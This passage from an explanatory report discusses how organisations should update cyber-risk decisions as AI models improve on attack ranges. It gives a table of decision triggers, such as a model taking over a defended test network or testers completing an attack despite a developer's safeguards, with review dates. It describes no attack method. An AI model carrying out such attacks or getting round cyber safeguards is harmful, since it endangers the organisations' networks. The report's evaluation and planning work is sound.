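The NCSC's warning that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date is well supported, because no publicly released model had finished even The Last Ones before April 2026. The NCSC addresses the warning to all organisations, which goes further than the test result supports. But reviewing an old risk analysis takes little effort, and an organisation with strong defences may reasonably decide after the review to change little.

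Overall, the advice was proportionate to the evidence available in December, though not to Zero Energy alone. The NCSC could have made this clearer by naming the evidence behind each priority.

### Decision rules with a condition and a date

A decision based on a conditional result should state which test condition, if it changed, would lead to a different choice, and when the decision will next be reviewed. The decision-maker can find that condition by checking each of the main ones.

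When a decision depends on who can use a capable model, decision-makers can use the gap between closed and open (downloadable) models to estimate when open models will match it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the gap of four to seven months holds, open models could match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027, so a review on 1 March would come before that range begins. The NCSC expects open models to match it at some point during 2027.

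The following rules are examples.

| Decision | What would change it | Next review |
|---|---|---|
| A company with no security team pays for monitoring before other improvements | Tests show that AI-run attacks rarely set off alerts | 1 March 2027 |
| A bank with a security team postpones rebuilding its internal network | A model takes over a test network with active defenders | When an evaluator publishes such a result, or by 1 March 2027 |
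| A government relies on developers to restrict access to their most capable models | A downloadable model solves Zero Energy or a similar range | When such a model appears, or by 1 March 2027 |
| A developer keeps a model on sale with its cyber safeguards on | Skilled testers complete a whole attack despite the safeguards | Before every change to the model or safeguards, and at least every three months |

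The second column should describe something observable. With an entry like "If AI becomes more dangerous", the bank's managers would argue about whether it had happened. The date is there in case nobody runs the right test, or someone does and the bank doesn't hear about it.

The hospital board that shut off remote access after reading about a model's success in six of ten attempts could instead have written:

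> We will keep remote access open for doctors and spend the money on security monitoring, because nobody was watching for intruders in the test. We will reconsider if a model takes over a test network while a security team is trying to stop it. Our head of security will look for new results by 1 March 2027 and report to the board even if there are none.
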